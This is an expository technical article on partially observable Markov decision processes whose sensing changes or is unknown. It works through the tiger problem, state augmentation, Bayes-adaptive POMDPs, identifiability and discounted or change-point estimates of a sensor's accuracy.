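# Agents whose perception changes: observation models that are learned, adapted or damaged

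## How decision models represent sensing and why they treat it as fixed

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts on a world whose state it cannot see directly. The agent might be a robot, a program or a person. It chooses its actions using observations that each give some information about the hidden state. The model originated in operations research, and artificial intelligence researchers took it up in the 1990s. It is now a standard way to represent decision problems with imperfect sensing.

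The model describes sensing with a single function, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. In the standard version, this function never changes and the agent knows it exactly. In practice, sensing can change. Lenses get dirty, microphones wear out, and a person with new glasses may misjudge the stairs for a day. Some programs can overwrite the data they are about to read. Researchers in robotics, neuroscience and the theory of artificial agents have separately studied what an agent should do when its sensing is uncertain or changing, and most of their work is easiest to understand as a departure from the fixed version.

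### The parts of a POMDP

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce the model through a robot that has to find its way around an office building. The robot sometimes overshoots when it turns, and to its sensors a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. The formal model has these parts:

- $S$, a finite set of states of the world;
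- $A$, a finite set of actions;
- $T(s, a, s')$, the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- $R(s, a)$, the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- $\Omega$, a finite set of observations;
- $O(s', a, o)$, the *observation function*: the probability that the agent observes $o$ after it takes action $a$ and the world lands in state $s'$.

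The set of observations $\Omega$ and the observation function $O$ represent all of the agent's sensing. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) gives the example of an office robot that can check a mailbox. If the robot is in the mailroom and there is mail, its sensor reports mail with probability 0.92. If the box is empty, the sensor reports mail with probability 0.05. Anywhere else in the building, it always reports no mail. These probabilities describe the sensor completely. The same format can represent a perfect sensor, where each state produces its own observation with probability 1, or no sensor, where every state produces the same observation.

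Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution $b$ over the states. Suppose it holds belief $b$, takes action $a$ and then observes $o$. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state $s'$:

$$b'(s') = \Pr(s' \mid o, a, b) = \frac{\Pr(o \mid s', a, b)\,\Pr(s' \mid a, b)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

Two substitutions turn this into something the agent can compute. Given the new state and the action, the old belief carries no further information about the observation, so $\Pr(o \mid s', a, b)$ is just $O(s', a, o)$. And $\Pr(s' \mid a, b)$ is a sum over all the states the world could have come from. The result is the belief update:

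$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The denominator is the same for every $s'$ and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. To update its belief, the agent uses the transition function to predict the probability of each next state from its old belief, multiplies that by the probability of its observation in that state, and rescales the results.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east works with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of the three plain squares, moves east, and does not see the goal. It then assigns the four squares probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, these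 become 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. Although the two observations were identical, the agent learned a good deal because it knew what its actions were likely to have done.

### The tiger problem

The best-known small POMDP comes from the same work. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the door with the reward scores +10, and opening the door with the tiger scores −100. The agent can also listen, which scores −1 and reports the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. Once the agent opens a door, the problem resets with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

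Listening does not move the tiger, so the transition step drops out and only the observation function matters. At the start the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.5, and opening either door is worth $(10 - 100)/2 = -45$. One report of "left" raises the belief to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door is then worth $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, so the agent does better to listen again. A second report of "left" gives

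$$b'(\text{left}) = \frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} = \frac{0.7225}{0.745} \approx 0.97$$

and the right-hand door is now worth about +6.7. Reports that disagree cancel exactly, so all that counts is how far one side leads. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best long-run policy, and it comes out very simple: keep listening until one side leads by two, then open the other door.

They also computed the best policy for an agent with an accuracy of 0.65, which has to wait for a lead of five. The tiger, the doors and the payoffs are the same in both versions, so the slower decision comes entirely from changing one number in the observation function.

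### Four things that "fixed" can mean

To call the observation function fixed is to make several assumptions at once, and they can fail separately.

One assumption is that the observation function stays constant. Boutilier and colleagues state this outright, taking observation probabilities to be "stationary (independent of the stage)", where a stage is one time step. Under this assumption, an ear that is right 85% of the time today will still be right 85% of the time next year.

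Decision models also assume that the agent knows its observation function. Kaelbling and colleagues address planning for an agent that already has a "complete and correct model of the world dynamics", and they leave how it might acquire one to other work. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* classes the whole model as "non-learning". This assumption is separate from the assumption that the function is constant. A new, unlabelled sensor may behave the same way every time even though the agent doesn't know its observation function. If a battery-powered sensor fades on a published schedule, the agent can know the function at each point even as it changes.

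In the standard model, the agent also cannot change the observation function $O$. $O$ depends on the agent's action, so the agent can choose between listening and looking, but nothing it does now will make its later listening more or less accurate.

Finally, the model gives the agent a complete list of possible observations in advance. An observation that is not on the list has no probability in any state, so the belief update has nothing to multiply by. The textbook chapter *Beliefs* handles a similar problem in its short program for the update. When an observation has zero probability under the model, the program replaces the belief with a uniform one. This is a sensible patch, but an agent that had spent an hour working out where it was would forget all of it after one reading that its designers hadn't expected.

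Modellers have good reasons to accept these assumptions. An agent that based its choices on its raw history would need a policy whose size grows exponentially with the history's length. Acting on the belief instead avoids this growth. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a properly computed belief is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that once the agent has it, no further detail about past actions and observations would improve its knowledge of the current state.

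An agent's belief summarises everything it has learned only if the observation function is known. Suppose one agent in front of the doors has listened once and heard "left", while another has listened eleven times and heard "left" six times and "right" five times. If both know that their accuracy is 0.85, both should hold a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and they should act identically. If the accuracy is in any doubt, the second agent also has some evidence that its hearing is unreliable, because its observations are split about as evenly as coin flips would be. Its belief about the tiger leaves out that evidence.

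A belief that summarises the agent's whole history can also serve as the state of a new decision problem in which nothing is hidden. The chapter *Exact Belief State Planning*, from the same textbook as *Beliefs*, credits this idea to a 1965 paper by K. J. Åström. For a finite number of steps, the value of acting optimally is then a convex surface made of flat pieces, which a computer can build up one step at a time before the agent acts. Even so, *State Uncertainty*, the textbook's introduction to the subject, calls exact solutions intractable for all but the smallest problems, and in 1998 Kaelbling and colleagues found that their improved algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. Given this difficulty, it's not surprising that few people wanted to add a sensor that changes over time.

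### Models that let the world change and hold the sensor still

The habit survives even in work whose whole purpose is to let things vary. Puthumanaillam, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Weathering Ongoing Uncertainty*, define a time-varying POMDP, or TV-POMDP, for cases like a robot boat in changing seas. The same engine thrust has different effects at different hours, so they give the transition function and the reward function a time index, $T_t$ and $R_t$. The observation function $O$ gets none. Their belief update accordingly combines a fresh estimate of the transitions with an observation probability that never moves:

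$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto O(s', a_t, o_t)\,\sum_{s} \hat{T}_t(s, a_t, s')\,b_t(s)$$

The hat on $\hat{T}_t$ marks it as an estimate. The boat has to learn the transitions as it goes, which it can do because the method assumes a known upper limit on how fast they change.

In the simulation, too, sensing stays fixed while movement becomes less reliable. The boat has 150 waypoints to follow, and the chance that it moves as intended falls steadily, but the random error in its position readings has a standard deviation of 1.5 metres throughout. The new method followed 117 waypoints, against 103 for the best of three alternatives. In a separate test with a steady wind and a constant 30% chance of a disturbance on each move, the new method followed 121 waypoints and one of those alternatives followed 129, so the new method's advantage comes from tracking the change. If the same swell had also made the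 position readings less accurate, the model would have had no term for that effect.

The mathematics does not require sensing to be fixed. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of agents that keep learning throughout their lives, defines a general problem in which every component may vary with time, including the observation function and the set of observations. *Breaking Feedback-Blindness* (2026) also gives the observation function a time index. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse of the TV-POMDP, in which transitions and rewards stay constant but the sensor's readings shift from one episode to the next.

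It is easy to add a subscript $t$ to the observation function to show that it may change over time, but the agent still needs some way to find out what the function has become.

### What an unnoticed change costs

The *observation function* is the true rule that links states of the world to observations, and the *observation model* is the agent's representation of that rule. The standard POMDP uses one symbol for both, which causes no problems as long as the two agree.

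Suppose the agent at the two doors has an observation model with an accuracy of 0.85, but its hearing has faded and the true accuracy is now 0.6. It hears "left" twice. It computes 0.97 as before and opens the right-hand door, expecting +6.7. The correct belief is

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} = \frac{0.36}{0.52} \approx 0.69$$

and at that belief the door is worth $0.69 \times 10 - 0.31 \times 100$, or about −24. Listening costs something too. With worse hearing the reports disagree more often, and it takes 3.8 listens on average to reach a lead of two, up from 2.7. Over a whole round the agent loses about 28 where it expects to gain about 4.

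The agent cannot detect the error from the update itself. The arithmetic is right, and the belief of 0.97 looks the same as one computed from a correct model. Kaelbling and colleagues come close to this point when they treat beliefs as the states of a new decision problem. They admit that the agent then appears to collect reward "for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the belief comes from correct observation and transition models, so it matches the true probabilities, and the agent's expected reward is the reward it will get on average. This reply is sound only as long as both models are correct.

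In this problem, overestimating the agent's hearing does more harm than underestimating it, because opening one wrong door wipes out the reward from ten right ones. If the agent's hearing had improved to 0.95 but its model hadn't changed, the best policy would still be to wait for a lead of two, so the outdated model would not reduce the agent's reward.

This fits the advice in *Beliefs*, which warns that the update "depends on having accurate observation and transition models" and recommends more spread-out probabilities when the true ones are poorly known. In the tiger problem, if the agent assumes an accuracy of 0.65 and waits for a lead of five when the true accuracy is 0.6, its expected reward from opening a door is about −3 rather than −24. But it needs about 19 listens to reach that lead, so the expected total for the round is still −22. If its hearing is undamaged, the extra caution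 lowers its expected reward by a little over 1 per round. The caution therefore sacrifices little but gives limited protection, and the agent never detects that anything is wrong with its hearing.

### Putting the sensor into the state

The agent can find out its sensor's condition through *state augmentation*, a standard method in which the modeller adds that condition to the hidden state. This needs no new mathematics because the sensor's condition, like the tiger's position, is a fact about the world that the agent cannot see.

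Write $m$ for the condition of the sensor, for instance "good" or "worn", and let each condition have its own observation function $O_m$. Let $M(m, a, m')$ be the probability that the condition changes from $m$ to $m'$ when the agent takes action $a$. The new states are pairs $(s, m)$. If the world and the sensor change independently of each other, the enlarged model is

$$T^{+}\big((s,m),a,(s',m')\big) = T(s,a,s')\,M(m,a,m')$$

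$$O^{+}\big((s',m'),a,o\big) = O_{m'}(s',a,o)$$

Although the sensor varies, $T^{+}$ and $O^{+}$ do not change with time, so the result is an ordinary POMDP and the same belief update applies, now to pairs.

*Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) contains a lemma of this type for a visible world whose rules switch at an unknown time. The hidden part of the state is an index for which set of rules is in force, and a matrix gives the probabilities of moving from one set to another. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a modeller can fold anything that changes into the hidden state and get a stationary POMDP back.

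At the two doors, let the agent start out thinking it equally likely that its hearing is good (0.85) or worn (0.6), and ignore any further wear within the round. It hears "left" twice. Adding up both possibilities, its belief that the tiger is on the left is

$$\frac{0.85^2 + 0.6^2}{(0.85^2 + 0.15^2) + (0.6^2 + 0.4^2)} = \frac{1.0825}{1.265} \approx 0.86$$

At a probability of 0.86, opening the right-hand door has an expected value of about −6, so this agent keeps listening where the naive one would have opened the door. The two reports agreed, which is more likely with good hearing than with worn hearing, so the probability that the agent's hearing is worn falls from 0.5 to 0.41. If they had disagreed, it would have risen to 0.65. The agent learns about its hearing from the same reports it uses to locate the tiger, without a separate test.

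Because $M$ may depend on the action, augmentation also covers sensors that wear out with use. Chandak and colleagues call change *passive* if it comes only from outside the agent and *active* if the agent's behaviour causes it. In their example, a robot gets a reward of 10 a day for running and 8 for walking, but running damages its motors and lowers the next day's reward for both. An agent that attributes the decline to bad luck will run every day, because running always gives the higher reward that day, and so it will keep making the damage worse. If the state includes the wear and $M$ includes the effect of running, the agent can weigh today's extra 2 against what it will lose later. It faces the same choice with a sensor that degrades with each use.

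Augmentation removes two of the four assumptions, because it lets the sensor change and lets the agent's actions affect it. But the modeller has to list the conditions the sensor can be in and specify the observation function for each, along with the rule for how the sensor moves between them. That rule must itself be known and constant.

Chandak and colleagues use the name *higher-order stationarity* for the idea that things change while "the way changes happen is fixed". They apply it to a policy's performance over time rather than to a sensor. They acknowledge that if changes are arbitrary, it may be impossible to predict anything useful about future performance, even when the changes are purely external. They also describe a motor that degrades for months with no visible effect and then breaks, so an agent that looks only at its past results gets no warning.

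Model size is another obstacle to including the sensor's condition in the state. Two positions of the tiger and two conditions of the ear make four states, which is manageable, but ten positions and five conditions make fifty. Puthumanaillam and colleagues leave time out of the state for this reason, since each time step would need its own copy of every state. Chandak and colleagues observe that the usual methods for learning from one long run require the agent to be able to return to any state repeatedly, but some changes are irreversible. For example, a health service cannot rerun last year, and a worn sensor does not become new again.

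Augmentation works well when the list of conditions and the law are available, and much of the practical work on failing sensors relies on it. When the accuracy is unknown, the agent has to learn it from the same observations it uses to learn about the world.

### Is it the world or the sensor?

That is harder than it sounds. Change the tiger problem so that the tiger may prefer one door, and let the agent listen once per round for thousands of rounds. It hears "left" 64% of the time. Perhaps the tiger is on the left in 70% of rounds and the agent's accuracy is 0.85:

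$$0.70 \times 0.85 + 0.30 \times 0.15 = 0.64$$

Or perhaps the tiger is on the left in 85% of rounds and the accuracy is 0.70:

$$0.85 \times 0.70 + 0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.64$$

Swapping the two numbers in the formula never changes the result. The data would also fit a tiger that is always on the left and a hearing accuracy of 0.64, or a tiger that is on the left 64% of the time and perfect hearing. A whole curve of combinations produces the same data, so no number of further rounds could narrow them down. Statisticians call this a failure of *identifiability*.

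The agent can find out whether its accuracy is 0.85 or 0.70 by listening twice in each round, while the tiger stays behind the same door. How often the two reports agree depends only on the accuracy, not on how often the tiger is behind each door. They agree in $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\%$ of rounds if the accuracy is 0.85, and in $0.70^2 + 0.30^2 = 58\%$ if it is 0.70. A hundred rounds would normally be enough to distinguish the two.

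The test cannot reveal that left and right have been swapped, however many times the agent listens, because an ear that is right only 15% of the time gives matching results exactly as often as one that is right 85% of the time. The agent would have to open a door to find out. The calculation also assumes that the errors on the two listens are independent. A broken sensor that is stuck on "left" gives the same result every time, so it looks perfect by this test.

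Ada and colleagues study the same ambiguity in a setting closer to engineering, where an agent learns to act from recorded data with accurate readings. At test time, every reading is off by an unknown amount that stays constant within an episode and changes between episodes, as when a robot's joints have a slightly different calibration error each day. In their notation, the agent observes $o = s + b$, where $s$ is its true position and $b$ is the offset. Infinitely many pairs of position and offset fit any single reading.

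Movement helps locate the agent because the offset cancels when the agent subtracts one reading from the next: $o_t - o_{t-1} = s_t - s_{t-1}$. Suppose an agent in a maze goes north for three steps and hits a wall. It must have started three steps south of a wall, which in the paper's example leaves four candidate regions. To choose among them, the method also forecasts the current episode's offset from the offsets of earlier episodes.

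Both solutions rely on some part of the world staying fixed. The tiger does not change doors between two listens, and the maze has the same walls it had in training. The TV-POMDP instead keeps the sensor fixed, which allows the boat to learn how the sea is changing. If both the world and the sensor can change, the ambiguity returns. Suppose the tiger is equally likely to start behind either door and switches doors between listens about a third of the time. An agent with an accuracy of 0.85 will then get two successive reports that agree 58% of the time, the same rate as an agent with an accuracy of 0.70 and a tiger that never moves. A third listen would separate these cases, because the first and third reports would agree only about 53% of the time if the tiger moves, but still 58% of the time if it doesn't. Even then, the agent must assume that the tiger's switching rate and its own accuracy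 stay constant over the three listens.

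## An agent that does not know how accurate its sensor is

If an agent does not know how accurate its sensor is, it has to find out while relying on the sensor. *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2007) proposed a model of this problem, and *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) developed the theory more fully. Both papers treat the unknown probabilities like the tiger's location in the standard model, as something hidden that the agent can hold a belief about. Learning about the sensor then becomes part of planning. Ross and colleagues trace the problem to A. A. Feldbaum's 1961 theory of dual control.

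### Tallies as part of the hidden state

Suppose for a moment that the agent could see the state after every step. It could then keep tallies. Write $\phi^a_{ss'}$ for the number of times action $a$ took the world from $s$ to $s'$, and $\psi^a_{s'o}$ for the number of times the agent observed $o$ after taking action $a$ and landing in $s'$. Its estimates of the transition and observation probabilities would be simple proportions:

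$$T_\phi(s,a,s') = \frac{\phi^a_{ss'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi^a_{ss''}} \qquad O_\psi(s',a,o) = \frac{\psi^a_{s'o}}{\sum_{o'}\psi^a_{s'o'}}$$

The tallies also show how firmly the agent should hold each estimate. Five correct reports and three wrong ones give an estimated accuracy of 0.625, and so do 500 and 300, but a new report should change the estimate much less after 800 reports than after eight. The *Dirichlet distribution* represents both the estimates and how firmly to hold them. It is a probability distribution over unknown probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, with a density proportional to $\prod_i p_i^{\,n_i - 1}$, where the $n_i$ are the tallies, or *Dirichlet counts*. When a new outcome arrives, Bayes' rule adds 1 to its count. Before the agent has any experience, the modeller sets imaginary counts as a prior, perhaps from the manufacturer's figures for the sensor.

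In a POMDP the agent cannot see the state, so it doesn't know which count to increase. A report of "left" is a correct report if the tiger is on the left and an error if it is on the right. Ross and colleagues deal with this by putting the counts into the hidden state. The result is the *Bayes-adaptive POMDP*, a POMDP $(S', A, \Omega, P', R', \gamma)$ whose states are triples $(s, \phi, \psi)$, which they call hyperstates. The actions $A$ and observations $\Omega$ are the original ones. The reward ignores the counts, so $R'(s,\phi,\psi,a) = R(s,a)$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. A single function gives the joint probability of the next hyperstate and the observation:

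$$P'(s,\phi,\psi,a,s',\phi',\psi',o) = T_\phi(s,a,s')\;O_\psi(s',a,o)\;\mathbb{1}[\phi'=\phi+\delta^a_{ss'}]\;\mathbb{1}[\psi'=\psi+\delta^a_{s'o}]$$

Here $\delta$ is a table of zeros with a single 1 at the position given by its indices, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. So the current transition estimate gives the probability of the next state, the current sensor estimate gives the probability of the observation, and exactly one count in each set increases by 1.

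The enlarged model is fully known, even though the agent started out knowing neither $T$ nor $O$. The agent can therefore use the ordinary belief update, with $T_\phi$ and $O_\psi$ as the probabilities, as long as it also increases the matching counts for each next state it considers. Planning also works as before, and it takes into account what the agent will learn about its sensor from an action, so the designer doesn't need a separate rule for when to experiment.

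This is state augmentation again, but the modeller no longer has to list the sensor's possible accuracies. Any accuracy between 0 and 1 is possible, and the prior counts make some more likely than others.

### The tiger problem with an uncertain ear

Suppose the agent at the two doors does not know its sensor's accuracy, which is the same on both sides. Its prior counts are 5 correct reports and 3 wrong ones, so its expected accuracy is 0.625. It hears "left" twice.

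If the tiger is on the left, both reports were correct. The probability of the first was 5/8, and after it the counts would have been 6 and 3, so the probability of another correct report was 6/9. If the tiger is on the right, both reports were wrong, with probabilities of 3/8 and then 4/9. The belief is

$$b(\text{left}) = \frac{\frac{5}{8}\cdot\frac{6}{9}}{\frac{5}{8}\cdot\frac{6}{9}+\frac{3}{8}\cdot\frac{4}{9}} = \frac{30}{42} \approx 0.714$$

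An agent that knew its accuracy was exactly 0.625 would have given "left" a probability of 0.735 after both reports. The uncertain agent is less convinced because, from its point of view, its errors are not independent. If the first report was wrong, its ear is probably worse than it thought, so a second error is more likely. As a result, the second report multiplied the odds on "left" by only 1.5, while the first multiplied them by 1.67.

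The agent has also learned something about its ear. Its counts are now 7 and 3 if the tiger is on the left, or 5 and 5 if it is on the right, so its expected accuracy is

$$0.714 \times 0.7 + 0.286 \times 0.5 \approx 0.643$$

The rise comes entirely from the two reports agreeing. A single report can't change the estimate, because when the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, the agent hears "left" half the time however accurate its ear is. If the reports had disagreed, the belief about the tiger would have gone back to 0.5, and the counts would have been 6 and 4 wherever the tiger was, giving an expected accuracy of 0.6.

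Ross and colleagues' version of the problem has separate counts for each side. With the same prior on both sides, two reports of "left" still give a belief of 0.714 that the tiger is on the left. But the agent's estimate of its accuracy rises to 0.68 for when the tiger is on the left and falls to 0.59 for when it is on the right. This is because a bias towards "left" in the agent's hearing would also explain the reports. Assuming equal accuracy on both sides rules out that explanation, so the agent learns faster if the assumption is true.

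### Why the calculation grows

After two reports the agent tracks two hyperstates. When the round ends and the tiger gets a new door, each hyperstate splits in two, unless the agent can find out where the tiger was. Each possible sequence of hidden states produces a set of counts, and Ross and colleagues prove that after $t$ steps the belief can contain up to $|S|^{t+1}$ hyperstates. With ten states, that is a million after five steps. The agent can merge sequences that lead to the same state with the same counts, which helps a lot in the tiger problem but much less in larger ones.

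The counts can also grow without limit. Ross and colleagues show that the modeller can cap them and keep the resulting error in value below any chosen $\varepsilon$, because adding 1 to a large count barely changes the estimate. The capped model is finite but still large. For the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.95 and an $\varepsilon$ of one point, their formula gives a cap of about 8.7 million counts for each state and action.

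In practice, the agent keeps only a limited number of hyperstates and plans a few steps ahead from its current belief. Three ways of choosing which hyperstates to keep have been compared: taking the most probable ones, selecting a set to preserve the belief's value, and sampling at random.

### Results in simulation

Ross and colleagues ran the tiger problem for 100 rounds at a time, with a true accuracy of 0.85 and the 5-and-3 prior. They compared the learning agent with one that planned from the prior without learning, and with one that knew the true model. The learning agent's return and its estimate of the sensor both improved. The agent did well keeping just two hyperstates if they were the most probable ones or the ones that best preserved value. Choosing hyperstates by random sampling did much worse, even when the agent kept 64.

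The same work includes a task called Follow, in which a robot has to stay close to one of two people who move differently. The robot knows exactly how its sensor behaves and learns only how the people move, so the task tests the method but not its ability to learn how a sensor behaves.

RockSample is a better test, in which a robot on a three-by-three board has two rocks to examine, each good or bad, and its sensor becomes less reliable with distance. Collecting a good rock scores +10 and a bad one −10. The robot knows that accuracy depends only on distance and is the same for good and bad rocks, but it doesn't know the accuracy at any distance. In one experiment, Ross and colleagues gave it four candidate models of its sensor, each with accuracies drawn at random between 0.45 and 0.95. After about 50 episodes, it did as well as a robot that knew the true sensor. When they instead centred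 the candidates on the true accuracies, with errors of up to 0.25 either way, the average return passed 6.3 within 30 episodes.

A robot that began with an overly optimistic prior, equivalent to 1 error and 16 correct readings at each distance, trusted its sensor too much, collected bad rocks and needed about 80 episodes to come close to the best return. That prior represented only 17 imaginary readings per distance, so a robot that had built up its confidence over thousands of real ones would have much more to unlearn.

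Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, replaced the short look-ahead with a planner that simulates many futures and concentrates on the actions that have done best so far. Each simulation draws a state and a set of counts from the belief. On the tiger problem, again with 5 correct and 3 wrong counts, the agent improved over 100 episodes and did better with more simulations per decision.

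Katt and colleagues' larger test is a computer network in which an administrator can ping machines to check them, or reboot them. With six computers, the model has 55,744 counts, of which only 2,496 describe sensing. The fastest version of the new planner reached a return of about −190 in under three seconds per action. The earlier look-ahead method produced a result in reasonable time only when it looked one step ahead with 50 hyperstates. This comparison is about planning speed, however, because the agent had an accurate model from the start. In a network of three computers, they did give the agent a faulty model, but the faults were in the transitions and the agent knew how accurate its sensor was.

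A table of counts cannot generalise from one state to another. If the state includes seven irrelevant yes-or-no features as well as the tiger's position, there are 256 states, each with its own counts of correct and wrong reports. What the agent learns about the accuracy of its hearing in one state doesn't help in the other 255. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs*, add the structure of the model to the hidden state to get around this. A hyperstate in their *factored* version is a triple $(s, G, \chi)$, where $s$ is the state, $G$ is a graph showing which features affect which others, and $\chi$ holds the counts that the graph requires. If the graph connects only the tiger's position to the report, the agent needs just two sets of counts, one for each position.

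Katt and colleagues tested this on the enlarged tiger problem, with a prior accuracy of 0.6 and a true accuracy of 0.85. In the agent's initial belief, each feature had an even chance of affecting the report. The agent with plain tables had still not learned after 400 episodes. The factored agent did learn, but it needed a safeguard, without which its average performance fell over time. The program approximates the belief with a limited sample of hyperstates, so every surviving hyperstate can end up with the same graph. Occasionally that graph left out the tiger's position. The agent then believed its reports had nothing to do with the tiger and opened doors at random, for an expected return of −45. The safeguard prevents this by sometimes generating new graphs and counts from the agent's whole history.

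The factored method also did well on two navigation tasks, but the uncertainty in those tasks was mostly about movement. The evidence on learning a sensor's accuracy comes only from small simulations, which are variants of the tiger problem and RockSample. Ross and colleagues wrote in 2011 that nobody had yet deployed Bayesian reinforcement learning in the real world.

### When the sensor can be learned

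Katt and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't see the true counts, and its belief about them may never converge, however much computing power it has. The proportions of the true counts would themselves converge to the true probabilities.

In the tiger problem, for example, the agent cannot tell by listening whether its ear is right 85% of the time or the tiger is behind the other door and its ear is right only 15% of the time. If the prior counts are 1 and 1, every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, so the two explanations remain equally likely. The agent's belief in "left" therefore stays at 0.5 however long it listens, and it always expects to lose 45 on average by opening a door. This is *label swapping*, where the names of the hidden states can be exchanged without changing what the agent observes.

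Prior counts of 5 and 3 break the tie, but only to a degree. They give an accuracy $p$ a prior density proportional to $p^4(1-p)^2$, so an accuracy of 0.85 starts out more likely than one of 0.15 by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.85}{0.15}\right)^2 \approx 32$$

More listening can't change these odds. If the true accuracy is 0.85, the agent's belief in the correct side levels off at 0.97. An agent that knows its accuracy would hold the same belief after hearing two more reports for one side than for the other. The prior's lead of 5 over 3 has the same effect as those two extra reports, and it is the agent's only reason to think that its sensor is right more often than wrong.

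The agent could settle this by opening a door if it learned from the result, but in the basic model it updates its belief from actions and observations alone. It uses the reward function only to plan, so a penalty of 100 points would leave its counts unchanged. Ross and colleagues warn of a more general problem. If an agent learns transitions and observations together from uninformative priors and ignores its rewards, it may settle on a model that predicts observations well and rewards badly. They say this problem goes away if the agent can observe its rewards and includes them in the update. At the two doors, an agent with the 1-and-1 prior could then open one door as an experiment. It would lose 45 points on average, and with an accuracy of 0.85 it would earn them back in about a dozen rounds.

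The robot in RockSample avoided this ambiguity only because its prior, with candidate accuracies from 0.45 to 0.95, almost ruled out a reversed sensor.

Some sensors are impossible to learn from for a simpler reason. Arrange the observation probabilities in a matrix with one column for each state. For an ear of accuracy $p$ it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} p & 1-p \\ 1-p & p \end{pmatrix}$$

At $p = 0.5$ the two columns are identical and the reports contain no information about the tiger. For any other value the matrix has full rank, meaning that no column is a weighted combination of the others, so different beliefs about the tiger predict different frequencies of reports. Proofs that an agent can learn a POMDP efficiently commonly assume such a *rank condition*. They also require the matrix to stay some distance from losing rank, usually measured by its smallest singular value, which is $|2p-1|$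 for this ear.

An agent needs a very long time to assess an ear whose accuracy $p$ is close to one half. Two reports in the same round agree with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2p-1)^2$. This is 24.5 percentage points above chance when $p = 0.85$, but only half a point above when $p = 0.55$. The agent would need about 3,000 times as many rounds to measure the smaller excess with the same relative precision.

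A sensor with fewer possible readings than there are states always fails the one-step condition. The row of four squares from Kaelbling and colleagues is an example, since the agent sees only "goal" or "not goal". The agent can still tell the squares apart by moving and watching when the goal appears, so versions of the condition exist for sequences of observations. The length of the sequence also matters in the two-door problem. If the tiger may be behind one door more often than the other, and the ear may be more accurate on one side, the agent has three unknown numbers to find. Two listens per round provide only two independent frequencies: how often both reports are "left" and how often both are "right". Three listens provide a third, which is enough to find all three numbers, except that the agent still can't rule out the swapped version.

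Researchers often state learning guarantees in terms of *regret*. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a gambler choosing among slot machines as the total the best machine would have paid minus what the gambler won. For a POMDP, the natural comparison is with the best policy under the true model. For the Bayes-adaptive model, Katt and colleagues instead prove that with enough simulations their planner acts almost optimally *given the agent's belief*. They note that the best policy for a mistaken belief can differ from the best policy for the world. If the prior is badly wrong and the data can't correct it, the agent may plan optimally for its belief and still do poorly.

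### When the sensor changes after all

This framework treats the sensor's accuracy as unknown but constant. If the accuracy does change, that assumption does more harm the longer the agent has been learning.

Make things easy for the agent and let it find out after each report whether the report was correct. After 1,000 listens with an accuracy of 0.85 it has counts of about 850 and 150. The ear then deteriorates to 0.6. After $n$ more listens the estimate is

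$$\frac{850 + 0.6n}{1000 + n}$$

The estimate takes another 1,000 listens to fall halfway, to 0.725, and 4,000 to fall to 0.65. The agent is also far too confident at the moment of the change, when its Dirichlet distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.01 but its estimate is wrong by 0.25.

An obvious remedy is to *discount* old counts by multiplying all of them by some factor $\lambda$ slightly below 1 before each new report. The total can then never exceed $1/(1-\lambda)$, so a new report always carries some weight. The price is a permanent random error in the estimate, even if the ear never changes:

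| $\lambda$ | Largest total count | Listens to move halfway to a new accuracy | Standard deviation of the estimate at accuracy 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.025 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.008 |

No row is best in general. The right choice depends on how often the ear changes, which the agent doesn't know either. (The cap on counts that Ross and colleagues introduced to keep the model finite also causes some forgetting, but at 8.7 million counts it would hardly ever matter.)

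Discounting is awkward for sensors that the agent seldom uses. Suppose the agent has a count of 100 for a second sensor and doesn't use it for 500 steps. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the count shrinks to about 0.7, and the next reading outweighs everything the agent had learned before. If the agent discounts only the sensors it is using, it will keep trusting one that failed while unused. Discounting also increases computation. With ordinary counts, a correct report and an error give the same total in either order, so the program can merge the two histories. With discounting, the totals depend on the order, so the number of hyperstates grows faster.

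A *change-point prior* allows for sudden changes. The modeller assumes that at each step the ear has a small probability, say 1 in 1,000, of acquiring a new accuracy drawn from the original prior. The agent weighs hypotheses about when the last change happened, and under each one it estimates the ear's accuracy using only the reports since that change. This fits the example much better. If the agent still finds out which reports were correct, it needs about 40 listens to conclude that its ear has probably changed, and until then it keeps nearly all the precision of its 1,000 earlier reports.

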